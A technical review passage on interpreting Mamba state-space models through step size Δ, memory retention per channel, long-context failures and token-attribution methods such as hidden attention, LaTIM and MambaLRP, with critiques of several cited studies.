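*Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* shows this kind of heat map for the 24 layers of Mamba-130M on the first five sentences of a collection of English stories. In several layers, Δ peaks at the start of each sentence. Across the whole collection, mean Δ in most layers was higher at sentence starts and declined as the sentence went on. It also rose where a large phrase ended or a new one began, with these boundaries measured by the distance between neighbouring words in the sentence's syntax tree. The paper concludes that many layers change their state a lot when a sentence begins and then tend to preserve it until the sentence ends.

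Layers 16 and 17, counting from zero, differ from the others in that their Δ responds less to sentence boundaries and declines over the course of the story. The researchers take this as a sign that these layers hold story-level information.

They then tested whether Δ predicts how long people spend on each word. The Natural Stories data come from 181 people who read ten stories totaling 10,245 words. Readers pressed a key to see each new word and could not go back. For each layer, the researchers fitted a linear regression to predict a word's reading time from the mean Δ of that word and the two before it, because a difficult word often slows reading of the words just after it. They scored each regression on words it had not been fitted to and corrected for testing many layers.

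They also added Δ to regressions that already contained word length, word frequency and position, and then to regressions that also contained surprisal. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability a language model gives a word, and is one of the best predictors of reading time. R² is the share of the variation in reading times that a regression accounts for.

| Already in the regression | Layers where Δ helps, 130M (of 24) | Best R² with Δ, 130M | Layers where Δ helps, 2.8B (of 64) | Best R² with Δ, 2.8B |
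|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 0.18 | 64 | 0.22 |
| Length, frequency, position | 10 | 0.50 | 29 | 0.51 |
| The same and Mamba surprisal | 8 | 0.53 | 32 | 0.53 |
| The same and GPT-2 surprisal | 8 | 0.54 | 26 | 0.54 |

The best single layer, layer 41 of the 2.8B model, reached an R² of 0.22, compared with 0.21 for surprisal from GPT-2, an older transformer. This is notable because Δ was not trained to predict reading. But simpler predictors also explain most of what Δ explains. Length, frequency and position alone give an R² of about 0.49, and adding Δ from the smaller model's best layer raises it to 0.50.

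The match is also much weaker in eye-tracking data. In the OneStop collection, 180 people read news articles normally while a camera followed their eyes. The best layer alone explained 4 percent of the variation in the time readers spent on a word before first leaving it, and 1 percent for the time before they moved past it. Layers 16 and 17 of the small model, the best two on the stories, did not stand out. The researchers speculate that readers who can't look back have to rely on memory in a way that normal readers don't.

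They interpret Δ as processing time, so a larger Δ should go with slower reading. It does in most layers that predict reading times on their own, but in layers 8, 9 and 10 of the small model, a larger Δ on a word goes with faster reading of that word. In layers 16 and 17, adding surprisal to the regression also makes the effect of the current word's Δ negative, and only the two preceding words keep a positive effect. Mamba does the same amount of arithmetic on every token whatever the value of Δ, so Δ represents time only in the continuous equation.

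### Knocking out layers

To test whether layers 16 and 17 carry distant information, the researchers disabled the memory of one layer at a time by setting the write factor B̄ to zero throughout that layer. This keeps the layer's hidden state empty but leaves the convolution and the D term working. Each input began with a six-digit passkey, continued with filler sentences such as "The grass is green", and ended by asking for the passkey. They ran 1,000 inputs at each of five lengths from 600 to 1,000 tokens.

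Accuracy dropped notably when they disabled layer 0, 7, 13, 16 or 17. Without layer 0 or layer 17 it was zero even at 600 tokens, and without layer 16 it was in the 10 percent range at 800. The knock-outs support the idea that layers 16 and 17 matter, but so do three layers that did not stand out in the heat map. The researchers note that these layers may be essential for processing any text. Placing a passkey directly before the question would have helped to separate the two explanations, but their shortest input was 600 tokens.

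They also argue from A. Across all layers, the values of exp(A) cluster near zero, while layers 16 and 17 have a larger share near 0.5, which they interpret as better retention. But exp(A) is the fraction of a mode's contents that remains after a token with Δ = 1, and actual step sizes can be far smaller. At Δ = 0.001, a mode with A = −16 keeps 98 percent of its contents per token, even though its exp(A) is about one ten-millionth. The cluster near zero is also roughly what the standard starting values of A produce, since 15 of the 16 have an exp(A) below 0.14. An exp(A) of 0.5 corresponds to A = −0.69, which gives slower decay than any starting value, so training did slow some modes in these layers.

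### Δ as uncertainty

*Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* also proposes that Δ measures uncertainty about the next state. In an ordinary Mamba, the old state and the input determine the new state exactly, so the researchers add random noise of constant strength Q to the continuous equation. During a token of duration Δ, a mode collects noise with variance Q(exp(2AΔ) − 1)/(2A). The entropy of the new state, a standard measure of uncertainty, can be calculated from the variances.

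The entropy formula can't be right as printed in the paper. Since A is negative, exp(2AΔ) − 1 is negative, and a negative number has no real logarithm. The variance formula is fine because both its numerator and denominator are negative. The sign was lost when the denominator was moved into the constant.

```
printed:    ½ · sum over n of log( exp(2 A_n Δ) − 1 )     + constant
corrected:  ½ · sum over n of log( 1 − exp(−2 |A_n| Δ) )  + constant
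```

The corrected entropy still rises with Δ, so the conclusion holds, but the rise soon levels off. For one mode with A = −1, increasing Δ from 0.1 to 1 adds 0.78 to the entropy, while increasing it from 1 to 2 adds only 0.06. The conclusion also follows almost directly from the assumption that noise accumulates at a steady rate, since more of it then builds up over a longer time. The researchers acknowledge that the result doesn't follow from the original, deterministic model, and that this uncertainty is different from uncertainty about the next word. A peak in a Δ heat map is therefore not evidence of any uncertainty in the model.

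### Repeating inputs

In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) used Δ to explain why a model recalls some parts of a list better than others. They gave Falcon-Mamba 7B lists of short statements such as "Mike likes Sara" and then asked for one of the names. The model best recalled statements near the beginning and end of the list. Its recall of the middle statements was even worse when every statement used the same verb, so the researchers suspected that repetition changes the step size.

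To test this, they built sequences of 64 tokens in which a token recurred every 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 positions. The last setting is effectively a random sequence. The mean of Δ over all layers and channels rose steadily with the repetition period. Heat maps of the individual layers showed that Δ repeated with the same period as the input and that its overall size grew with depth, especially for long periods. They concluded that step sizes are smaller and forgetting is slower when the input repeats rapidly than when it is varied.

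They also calculated how much each position contributes to the hidden state at the last token. The early tokens of random sequences contributed strongly, while those of rapidly repeating sequences contributed weakly. If varied input caused fast forgetting, the early tokens of random sequences should have contributed least.

Both results can be true because Δ controls how strongly a token is written to the state as well as how fast the state decays. If Δ has the same value at every token, the contribution of a token n positions back is proportional to Δ × exp(−|A|Δn). This grows with Δ until Δ reaches 1/(|A|n) and then shrinks. For the first of 64 tokens and A = −1, the contribution peaks at a Δ of about 0.016. Doubling Δ from 0.005 to 0.01 lowers retention from 73 to 53 percent but raises the first token's contribution by 46 percent, because it also doubles the strength of the write. Doubling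 Δ from 0.05 to 0.1 cuts the contribution by more than 90 percent.

Averaging over channels could also explain this. Airlangga and colleagues found that a small subset of channels keeps early tokens for a long time, and Δ could stay near zero in those channels while the mean rises. Plotting Δ for these channels alone would help decide between the explanations.

The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of the effect. The caption of the plot averaged over layers links longer periods to larger Δ, while the caption of the per-layer heat maps links them to smaller Δ and slower forgetting in early layers. Early layers could show the opposite trend to the average, but the text describes them as showing no strong change in Δ. Elsewhere the paper attributes the poor recall of repetitive lists to faster forgetting, although its own measurements link rapid repetition to small Δ. The experiment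 shows that mean Δ responds to repetition, but it doesn't explain the dip in recall.

### Market regimes that were not there

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) made a similar misreading in a study of share prices, and took it much further before they caught it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, they trained a six-layer Mamba on about 21 years of daily data for 50 large American companies, mainly to predict each share's return over the next five days. They wanted to know whether the model had learned to distinguish rising, falling and sideways markets, known as regimes.

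They broke the hidden states down with sparse autoencoders, small networks that represent each state as a few active features from a large dictionary. In an earlier version of the study, a classifier recovered the regime from these features with a perfect F1 score of 1.00 (F1 combines the share of cases a classifier finds with the share of its calls that are right). They also used Δ to assign roles to layers. For example, they called layer 2 a "crisis detector" because its mean Δ was 1.450 in one condition and 1.344 in another. A statistical test had flagged at least 497 of the 512 channels as sensitive to the regime.

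The regime labels came from a separate statistical model of market returns, volatility and interest rates. The Mamba received some of the same quantities as inputs, so it could calculate the label from them, and a small extra training objective rewarded it for predicting the regime. Roy and colleagues tested every combination of the shared inputs and the extra objective, and neither alone raised F1 above about 0.40.

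With both removed, F1 fell to 0.398. A simple classifier on the raw inputs scored 0.435, and features from a Mamba with random, untrained weights scored 0.364. Accuracy was still 0.776, but a classifier can reach that by getting the most common regime right. On labels that shared nothing with the inputs, the trained model's features scored 0.343, compared with 0.315 for random features.

The earlier version had passed several standard checks, including tests on later years and on the crises of 2008 and 2020. Those checks couldn't expose the problem because the inputs and labels overlapped in every period.

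The layers also no longer had distinct roles. In the controlled model, mean Δ was between 0.717 and 0.732 in every layer and regime, and it differed by about one percent between falling and rising markets. The formula printed for this model's Δ has no bias, so a step-size projection that always returned zero would give Δ = 0.693. The measured means are close to this value, which suggests that the gates may have learned very little. The model could not predict returns either (R² = −0.008).

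The size of the effect also depended on whether Δ was averaged over channels first. Regime accounted for 6 to 17 percent of the variation in a layer's mean Δ, but only about 3 percent in a typical selected channel. Averaging over channels cancels much of the noise, which makes a faint shared trend look stronger than it is in any one channel.

Finally, they tested whether spikes in Δ mark a change of regime. To find out what chance would produce, they shifted the true dates of the changes around the calendar 1,000 times, keeping the spacing between them. At the detector's best setting, 2.4 percent of its signals were correct, compared with 2.1 percent for the shifted dates.

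### Controls for a plot of Δ

Roy and colleagues recommend their controls for financial models, but the same checks apply to a heat map of Δ on text.

- Draw the same plot for an untrained model. Δ is a function of the input, so even random weights give different words different step sizes, and a periodic input will produce a periodic Δ. Neither Airlangga and colleagues nor the reading-time researchers report this comparison.
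- Find out how well the raw inputs do without the model. For text, these include word length, frequency and position. The reading-time study made this comparison, which is how it's possible to tell that Δ adds about 0.01 to R² and not 0.18.
- Use labels that come from neither the model's inputs nor its training objective. Human reading times qualify. Sentence starts are more doubtful, because punctuation marks them in the text, and a peak there may be a response to the full stop alone. Text without punctuation, or with full stops inside abbreviations, would help to tell the difference.
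- Report the size of an effect as well as its significance. On the eye-tracking data, 61 of the 64 layers in Mamba-2.8B still added significantly to a regression with all the controls and GPT-2 surprisal, yet no layer alone explained more than 3 percent of the variation in first-pass reading time. For memory, the most useful unit is retention. In the first layer of the financial model, mean Δ was 0.725 in falling markets and 0.718 in rising ones. At those values, a mode with A = −1 keeps 48.4 percent of its contents from one day to the next in a falling market and 48.8 percent in a rising one.

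## Finding the channels that keep information for a long time

A layer's average step size can hide the few channels that retain early text, so researchers have to examine each channel separately to find them. Airlangga and colleagues do this by applying a threshold to each channel's retention. They use the result to explain why Mamba models recall the start of a list better than its middle.

### The long-memory test

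The test runs the model once on a single input and records Ā for every token. For each channel in each layer, it then takes these steps:

1. Multiply Ā over all tokens from the second to the last one before the question. This gives each mode's retention of whatever the first token wrote.
2. Count the modes whose retention is at least τ.
3. Divide the count by the number of modes, which is 16 in these models.
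4. Label the channel long-memory if the resulting fraction exceeds p.

The main results use τ = 0.7 and p = 0.7, so at least 12 of a channel's 16 modes must retain 70 percent or more of the first token's write. If A still had its default starting values of −1 to −16, the slowest mode would have to retain 97 percent for the twelfth-slowest, with A = −12, to retain 70 percent. A channel whose slowest mode retained 74 percent would fail, because even its second-slowest mode would retain only 55 percent. The test therefore finds channels in which most modes are slow and misses those with only one or two slow modes. Setting p to zero would catch both kinds, since one mode above τ would then be enough.

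### Recall at the start and end of a list

In the recall task, the model has to supply the object of a subject-relation-object statement such as "Mike likes Sara". The lists have 8 to 128 statements, with one token per word, and Airlangga and colleagues generated 50 sequences for each position in the list. Falcon-Mamba 7B recalls statements better at both ends of the list than in the middle, so a plot of its accuracy against position is U-shaped. Psychologists call the advantage at the start primacy and the advantage at the end recency.

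The long-memory channels in Falcon-Mamba cluster in a few layers, especially layer 17. Layer 17 also stood out in the reading-time study of Mamba-130M, but the shared number isn't meaningful because that model is much shallower. Layer 17 is more than two thirds of the way through Mamba-130M and about a quarter of the way through Falcon-Mamba.

To test whether these channels matter, the researchers set Ā to zero at the first statement in the labelled channels of the three layers that had the most of them. Recall of the first object dropped sharply. Doing the same to an equal number of random channels left recall largely intact. The drop also appeared with 16 and 32 statements.

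They then varied τ and p between 0.5 and 0.9. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.7, cutting the channels in a single layer was enough to cause a clear drop, and cutting them in more layers made the drop larger. Mamba 1.4B behaved similarly, but its drop was largest when channels were cut in three layers with both thresholds at 0.5. At 32 statements its drop was smaller, probably because the model was already poor at recalling the first statement.

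The cut sets Ā to zero at a token. Because Ā multiplies the old state, this erases what the channel held before that token but keeps what is written at the token itself. Airlangga and colleagues describe the cut as blocking early information from entering the channels, which isn't quite accurate. At the first token, the cut would do nothing because the state is still empty. What it removes therefore depends on exactly which tokens of the statement it covers.

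The random channels are also a weak comparison. Most channels are fast, and a fast channel would have lost its trace of the first statement before the question arrived anyway. The experiment shows that slow channels matter more than fast ones for old information, which their definition nearly implies. Channels that narrowly miss the threshold would make a stronger comparison.

Retention alone cannot explain primacy either, because a mode never retains an earlier token better than a later one. If it keeps 70 percent of what the first token wrote, it keeps at least 70 percent of every later write. The labelled channels explain how the first statement can survive, but not why the model recalls it better than the tenth. When the researchers filled layer 31's starting state with random numbers between 0 and 1 instead of zeros, recall of the middle statements improved and the U-shaped recall curve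 flattened, so the empty starting state may favour early items.

Decay does predict better recall of recent tokens. Inserting random tokens between the list and the question lowered accuracy at every position, especially for the most recent statements. Mamba also doesn't remember early tokens well in every task. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) tested how well text can be reconstructed and found that tokens at the beginning were forgotten up to six times more than tokens at the end.

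### How the label depends on length and text

Retention stays above 0.7 only if |A| times the accumulated Δ is below −ln 0.7, or 0.357. The mean of |A|Δ must therefore be below 0.0036 over 100 tokens and below 0.00036 over 1,000. A mode with a constant |A|Δ of 0.002 passes at 100 tokens, where it retains 82 percent, but fails at 1,000, where it retains 14 percent.

The lists in the recall task run from about 32 to about 512 tokens, counting full stops, so the same τ is 16 times stricter on the longest list than on the shortest. Airlangga and colleagues found that the useful value of τ fell as the lists grew. They took this as a sign that more channels were involved in remembering long lists, but the lower τ may select the same channels. Time constants are easier to compare because they don't depend on list length when Δ is steady.

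The label also depends on the text, because Δ does. One token with |A|Δ = 0.4 reduces a mode's contents to 67 percent, which disqualifies the mode regardless of the other tokens. A single forward pass therefore shows only what a channel did on one input. Cutting channels picked from one list also affected recall on other lists in the same format, which suggests that the channels play a similar role across those lists. It doesn't show that the same channels have long memories on prose or code. Supporting that claim would require running the test on many texts of different kinds and reporting how often each channel passes.

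### Global and local channels

Ye, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LongMamba*, sorted channels to help Mamba models handle texts longer than those they were trained on. For individual channels of Mamba-130M, they plotted how strongly each token influences the output at later tokens. They defined a channel's receptive field as the region where this influence exceeds 0.001. On 2,000 tokens, the training length, most channels reached back only a short way (local channels), while others covered the whole text (global channels). On 16,000 tokens, the global channels no longer reached back to the beginning.

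To sort the channels automatically, they calculate each mode's retention over the training length, average it over the channel's modes, and call the channel global if the average exceeds a threshold θ. For each model, they tried eleven values of θ and kept the one with the highest accuracy on LongBench-E, a set of long-document tasks. The chosen thresholds imply very different time constants for a channel's slowest mode, which the table lists along with the time constant that τ = 0.7 requires of a mode in the recall task.

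| Model and text | Length | Retention required | Minimum time constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba 7B, 8 statements | about 32 tokens | 0.7 | about 90 tokens |
| Falcon-Mamba 7B, 128 statements | about 512 tokens | 0.7 | about 1,400 tokens |
| Mamba-2 1.3B, training length | 2,000 tokens | 0.05 | about 670 tokens |
| Zamba2 1.2B, training length | 4,000 tokens | 10⁻⁵ | about 350 tokens |
| Mamba 1.4B, training length | 2,000 tokens | 10⁻³⁰ | about 29 tokens |

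Zamba2 is a hybrid that combines state-space layers with attention. In Mamba 1.4B, the slowest mode of a "global" channel can lose 63 percent of its contents every 29 tokens, and the channel may retain nothing measurable from 2,000 tokens back. In that model, "global" describes channels that are worth modifying, not necessarily ones that keep information for a long time.

The exact threshold θ also makes little difference to accuracy. For Mamba-2 1.3B, thresholds from 0.00001 to 0.075 gave average scores between 14.9 and 17.3 percent, compared with 8.2 percent for the unmodified model. Ye and colleagues tuned θ on the same benchmark, but the gain is much larger than the variation between thresholds. The results are just as consistent with a continuous range of memory lengths as with two distinct kinds of channel.

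Their modification freezes the state of global channels at every token whose Δ is below a cutoff. The cutoff rises with the length of the text to keep total decay close to its level at the training length. The modification raised the average score of Mamba 1.4B on LongBench-E from 8.4 to 17.3 percent. In one test where Zamba2 had to retrieve a passkey hidden among 32,000 tokens of essays, accuracy rose from 0 to 73 percent.

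### Effective receptive fields and training length

Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues (2024), in *DeciMamba*, had earlier traced the same failure to excessive decay, but they worked with whole layers. They measure how far back a layer effectively reaches by averaging the distance to earlier tokens, weighted by influence:

```
mean distance = sum over j of (L − j) · |α(L,j)| / sum over k of |α(L,k)|
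```

Here α(L,j) is the weight of token j in the output at the last token, L. It combines retention with the write and read maps.

They trained models of 80 million parameters on texts of various lengths and then gave the models longer inputs. The mean distance kept growing, but it fell sharply as a share of the input. They concluded that the training length sets a model's effective receptive field, even though the recurrence has no limit.

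In most layers of Mamba-130M, the accumulated Δ grew linearly with input length, consistent with a steady average step size. In layers 16 and 17, which retain information from furthest back, it started small and grew exponentially, so their average step size must have been larger on longer inputs. A time constant measured on 2,000 tokens would therefore overestimate how much these two layers retain over 16,000 tokens.

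DeciMamba scores each token's importance by its mean Δ over all channels. Starting at a chosen layer, it keeps the highest-scoring tokens and removes the rest before the recurrence. The researchers trained Mamba-130M to find a passkey in 2,000 tokens. The ordinary model then found it reliably in up to 8,000 tokens and 80 percent of the time in 16,000, while the modified model was reliable up to 128,000. When the task was to pick the right document out of 100, DeciMamba raised accuracy from 5.7 to 37.0 percent.

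Choosing tokens by Δ also worked better than choosing them at random, so Δ carries information about a token's importance. But the method works only at certain depths. Removing tokens from layer 8 onwards made the passkey model fail completely, and starting at layer 12 worked best. In the early layers, Δ is well above zero for all tokens, and the researchers suspect that these layers don't yet distinguish the important tokens from the rest.

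DeciMamba and LongMamba both reduce the total decay by skipping tokens. Their success could mean that the unmodified models forget too much or that their state holds too much, because a skipped token neither decays the state nor adds to it.

### States that never learn to forget

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stuffed Mamba*, argue that over-retention is the problem. They asked Mamba-2 models to recall a passkey hidden in repetitive filler. All but the smallest model were nearly perfect up to 8,000 tokens, and all did badly or failed completely beyond 16,000. The models failed even when the passkey came shortly before the question, which is hard to explain by decay.

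The researchers then calculated how much of the first token's contribution to the hidden state remained in the first eight heads of layer 38 of Mamba-2 370M. After 8,000 tokens, three of the eight heads retained more than 99.7 percent of it, which corresponds to a time constant of over 2.5 million tokens. They reported similar heads in other layers.

The proposed explanation is that items whose addresses in the state overlap interfere with each other, and that without decay this interference accumulates until it obscures the answer. In some heads, the variance of the state rose steeply on long inputs, mostly because of a few outlier channels.

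However, high retention alone doesn't show this. A head in the frozen state that Horbatko describes also retains everything, but it writes too little to fill its hidden state. A researcher has to plot Δ and write size alongside retention to rule out a frozen head.

Chen and colleagues also made the models forget more, without retraining them. One method multiplied every decay factor by 0.9999 and every write by 0.75. The change to the decay looks tiny, but it multiplies retention by 0.45 over 8,000 tokens and by 0.04 over 32,000. The other method subtracts what remains of an older state from the current one:

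```
windowed state = h_t − (retention from t−r to t) · h_(t−r)
```

This leaves exactly the contributions of the last r tokens. Both methods reduced the rise in prediction error on long texts. The window is the cleaner test because it doesn't change the strength of the recent contributions.

An older public project, also called LongMamba, multiplies Δ by a constant such as 0.5. This raises retention, yet it also reduced the error on long texts. The smaller Δ weakens every write as well, so a lower error doesn't by itself show that a model was retaining too much. When Chen and colleagues tried various multipliers for Δ on the passkey task, accuracy stayed near zero.

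They blame training texts that are too short for the size of the state. If a whole training text fits in the state, the model can do well in training without learning to discard anything. They trained a 370M model from scratch on 512-token texts. As training went on, it got better at finding passkeys within 512 tokens and worse at finding them in longer inputs.

They then trained models with different state sizes on texts of up to 256,000 tokens and tested them on inputs of a million tokens. They counted a model as having learned to forget if its loss never exceeded twice the highest loss within its training length. The training length needed to meet this criterion grew by about 5,200 tokens for every million numbers in the state, and was about 62,000 tokens for Mamba-2 370M, whose state has 12.9 million numbers. The criterion uses loss rather than retention, so forgetting is inferred. The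 longest input in which a model could reliably find a passkey grew exponentially with state size, reaching about 256,000 tokens for Mamba-2 370M. The filler text around the passkey was repetitive, so longer inputs contained hardly any extra information.

Chen and colleagues take the original training length of the released Mamba-2 models to be 8,000 tokens, but later work disputes this. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, 2025) gives it as 2,048, and Gu co-designed Mamba-2. Ye and colleagues also put it at about 2,000 for the 1.3B model. If the shorter length is right, the models that found passkeys at 8,000 tokens were already working at about four times their training length.

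### Unfamiliar states

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu compared a model's predictions for the next token with and without the beginning of the text. At 8,192 tokens, removing the earliest tokens greatly changed the predictions of Mamba-2 1.3B, which fits the view that it retains too much. But they attribute the failure to training: the model is trained only on states that develop from zeros over a short text, and it handles other states badly.

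They trained the released models for another 100 steps, about 0.02 percent of the original training, and usually started each text from the final state of a different one. This kept prediction quality from deteriorating at lengths of up to 32,000 tokens. The norm of the state, a measure of its overall size, was still higher than before at almost every position, so large states are not harmful in themselves.

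This suggests that long training texts aren't always necessary. It doesn't directly contradict the threshold in *Stuffed Mamba*, because Chen and colleagues used a stricter test, on a million tokens. They also carried the state over from one training text to the next, but that apparently wasn't enough to pass the test at every training length.

The models trained this way had not simply learned to ignore tokens from far back in the input. With a related method, which starts training texts from random states that resemble real ones, a 780M model learned the passkey task on inputs of 2,048 tokens and then found every passkey in inputs of 256,000 tokens.

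Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Modulation*, attribute the failure to the values of A. They measured state norms across the layers of Mamba-2 1.3B on mathematical texts. The largest norm rose from 131 at 1,000 tokens to 1,331 at 8,000 and then levelled off, while the smallest fell from 0.0046 to 0.0007. They report that rescaling A improves performance on long texts in cases where rescaling Δ fails. This may be because rescaling Δ also changes what is written to the state, while rescaling A does not.

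### What high retention predicts about recall

If every mode in a layer has lost nearly all of a write, the layer can't recall the fact from that write, although another layer may still hold it. High retention is much weaker evidence that the layer can recall the fact, because it only shows that the write is still part of the sum in the hidden state.

*Overflow Prevention Enhances Long-Context Recurrent LLMs* (Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of facts while keeping the text length fixed. The researchers gave an instruction-tuned Falcon-Mamba 7B between 15 and 160 key-value pairs, padding every input to 1,200 tokens. As the number of pairs grew, accuracy fell from slightly above 80 percent until the model recalled only a few pairs. Length can't explain this decline, although retention may have differed across inputs because padding and facts may have different step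 sizes. When the researchers split the input into chunks and had the model answer from the most relevant one, accuracy no longer depended on the number of pairs.

In the model without decay that Koren and colleagues studied, every pair has a retention of exactly 1, so decay cannot explain why recall fails when there are too many pairs. The errors from the wrong pairs partly cancel, so their sum typically grows with the square root of the number of pairs, but it eventually outweighs the correct value.

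A larger state has room for more information. *StateX* (2025) enlarged the states of pretrained models and improved their retrieval from long texts, although in Mamba-2 it also reset A and the bias of the step size, so decay may have changed as well. State size alone doesn't determine how well a model retains information. *Naju* (2026) compared three architectures, including Mamba-2, each with 16,384 numbers in the state of every layer, and found substantial differences on tests of retention and overwriting.

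A model can also fail because it barely writes a token to its state, in which case even perfect retention preserves little of it. Yarden and colleagues found that the gates in the layers that matter may not respond to the relevant token in time.

Anyone using retention to predict recall should therefore test recall in two ways. Adding facts at a fixed input length shows how much interference the model tolerates. Adding filler to the same set of facts mainly tests decay, provided the filler writes little to the state.

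## Tracing which earlier tokens reach an output

A token can remain in the hidden state without affecting a given output. Its weight in a later output is its retention multiplied by how strongly the layer wrote it and how strongly the later token's read map picks up that part of the state.

### The weight of one token in another's output

The weights come from substituting the update into itself. For three tokens and an initially empty state, leaving out the D term,

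```
h_1 = B̄_1 x_1
h_2 = Ā_2 B̄_1 x_1 + B̄_2 x_2
y_3 = C_3 Ā_3 Ā_2 B̄_1 x_1  +  C_3 Ā_3 B̄_2 x_2  +  C_3 B̄_3 x_3
```

Each term in y_3 belongs to one token. In general, the weight of token j in output t is

```
α(t,j) = C_t · (Ā_(j+1) · … · Ā_t) · B̄_j
```

In a channel with 16 modes, this weight is a sum of 16 products, one per mode. DeciMamba uses the same weights to measure how far back a layer reaches.

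For a single mode with A = −1, B = C = 1 and step sizes of 1, 0.1 and 0.5, the released write factor, ΔB, gives the following weights in the third output.

| Token | Δ | Retention at token 3 | Write factor | Weight in output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.549 | 1 | 0.549 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.607 | 0.1 | 0.061 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The oldest token has the largest weight despite having the lowest retention, because its large step size strengthened its write to the state without decaying it. With the exact write factor from the original paper, the weights would instead be 0.347, 0.058 and 0.393, and the newest token would come first. A script that applies the paper's formula to a released model can therefore rank tokens in the wrong order.

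If B_1 is zero, the first token's retention is still 0.549, but its weight is zero because the layer wrote nothing to the state for that token. If C_3 is zero instead, all three weights in the third output are zero. This doesn't change the state, so a fourth token could still read it.

### Hidden attention

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, arrange these weights in a matrix with a row for each output and a column for each input. For the example, it is

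```
         x_1     x_2     x_3
y_1     1.000     0       0
y_2     0.905   0.100     0
y_3     0.549   0.061   0.500
```

Mamba's matrix of weights over earlier tokens is called hidden attention because a transformer's attention layer also computes each output as a weighted sum over earlier positions, with weights that depend on the text. But Mamba's weights can be negative, and a row doesn't have to add up to 1. Mamba also has far more matrices than a transformer because each channel has its own. The 370M model produces 98,304 for a single text, or about 1.6 million if the modes are kept separate.

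Ali and colleagues applied a softmax to each row of the matrices before plotting them, which makes all entries positive and each row sum to 1. The plots show the first 64 tokens. The researchers compared Mamba-130M with Pythia-160M, a transformer of similar size. The maps looked alike, and in both models links between distant tokens appeared in the deeper layers.

The softmax makes the strength of those links hard to judge. It turns the third row of the example into 0.39, 0.24 and 0.37, so a ninefold difference between the first two tokens shrinks to a factor of 1.6. If C_3 were zero, the plot would show a value of 1/3 for each token, which looks like evenly spread attention even though the output would read nothing from the state. Ali and colleagues warn that some of the diffuse columns in their plots have little activity before normalisation. Dividing the absolute weights by the largest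 one keeps their proportions but hides their signs.

Attention rollout, a procedure from work on transformers, combines the matrices into a single map of the whole network. It averages them over each layer's channels, adds the identity matrix to represent the residual stream, and multiplies the results across layers. The identity gives the residual stream a weight of 1 in every layer, however large the block's output is relative to it.

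### What the matrix leaves out

The weights are exact for the recurrence, given the values of Δ, B and C that the model computed, but they leave out the output gate and the mixing that the convolution and lower layers already did in x_j. In the recall task that Koren and colleagues studied, the column for "3" carries the pair "B 3", so a large weight there doesn't show which of the two tokens mattered.

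Averaging the weights over channels loses more information. Weights of 0.5 in one channel and −0.5 in another average to zero, although both channels may change the output. Two channels with positive weights can also cancel each other later if the block's final projection maps them to opposite directions.

A harder problem is that the matrix depends on the input. Suppose that x_2 is zero in the example's channel, so the second token contributes nothing to y_3. Its step size still depends on all the layer's channels, and a different token there might have Δ = 2 instead of 0.1. The first token's weight would then fall from 0.549 to 0.082, so the second token can reduce the first token's contribution by 85 percent without contributing anything itself.

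### Adding the convolution and the gate

Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, extended the matrix to cover most of the block:

```
H = gate × α × sigmoid × convolution
```

The convolution becomes a matrix containing shifted copies of its four weights. The sigmoid values that SiLU used in the run and the gate values can each go on the diagonal of a separate matrix. Mamba-2 also needs a diagonal matrix for its normalisation factors.

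One test used the maps from an image classifier to separate the main object from the background. The full matrix labelled 79.6 percent of pixels correctly. Accuracy fell to 75.1 percent without the gate and to 70.0 percent without the convolution. The recurrence alone reached 72.4 percent, so adding only the gate lowered accuracy.

On text, the new matrix improved on the original by about 2 percent on one measure and over 10 percent on another. The caption of the results table gives the wrong direction of improvement for both measures, so it makes the new matrix look worse.

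*LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) also carries each token's share through the final projection, which gives a vector for what token j adds to the residual stream at position t. Summing over channels at this stage correctly accounts for cancellation between them. The score is either the vector's length or how much closer the vector brings the sum to the block's actual output.

One method divides x_j among the four positions in the convolution by applying SiLU to each position's part separately. This introduces an error because SiLU of a sum is not the sum of the SiLUs. If two tokens contribute 2 and −2, the true result is SiLU(0) = 0, but the separate parts add up to 1.52. Zimerman and colleagues avoid this error by multiplying both parts by the sigmoid of their sum. In a 48-layer Mamba-2, the reported error rose from 0.21 in the first third of the layers to 0.57 in the last third. Removing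 the nonlinearity and training the model further reduced the error to zero with almost no loss in translation quality.

Pitorro and Treviso trained small models to copy a string of 50 tokens, a task where the correct source of each output is known. They scored the maps by average precision, which is 1 when every true source ranks above all other tokens. In Mamba-2, LaTIM scored 0.86 and hidden attention scored 0.49. In Mamba-1, the best version of LaTIM scored 0.47 and hidden attention scored 0.36.

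The LaTIM paper also compares the maps with human word alignments for German–English translation. For the 130M Mamba-1, the error rate was 0.46 with LaTIM and 0.84 with hidden attention, using the best layer for each. MambaLRP, which covers all layers at once, had an error rate of 0.50, while the version of LaTIM that combines layers had 0.68. Choosing the best layer requires the human alignments, so the single-layer error rates are lower than one should expect without them. The alignments also show which source word a good translator would use, but a model may rely on other words.

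### Passing relevance backwards

*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari et al., 2024) divides the model's output score among the inputs, layer by layer. The total should be conserved, so if the score is 5, the relevance of all the tokens should add up to 5. The simplest method, multiplying each input by its gradient, breaks this rule in three places, and *MambaLRP* corrects each one.

- In SiLU, they treat the sigmoid as a constant.
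- In the recurrence, they treat Ā, B̄ and C as constants. The gradient of y_t with respect to x_j is then exactly α(t,j), so the hidden attention weight reappears, now multiplied by the actual input and carried through the rest of the network.
- At the output gate, the gradient method counts the product of two factors twice, once for each factor. They treat half of the product as a constant, which gives each factor half the relevance.

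A test of the relevance scores removed inputs once from most to least relevant and once in reverse, then measured the gap between the two curves of the model's output. A larger gap means a better ranking.

| Method | Film reviews, Mamba-130M | Images, Vision Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.078 | −0.018 |
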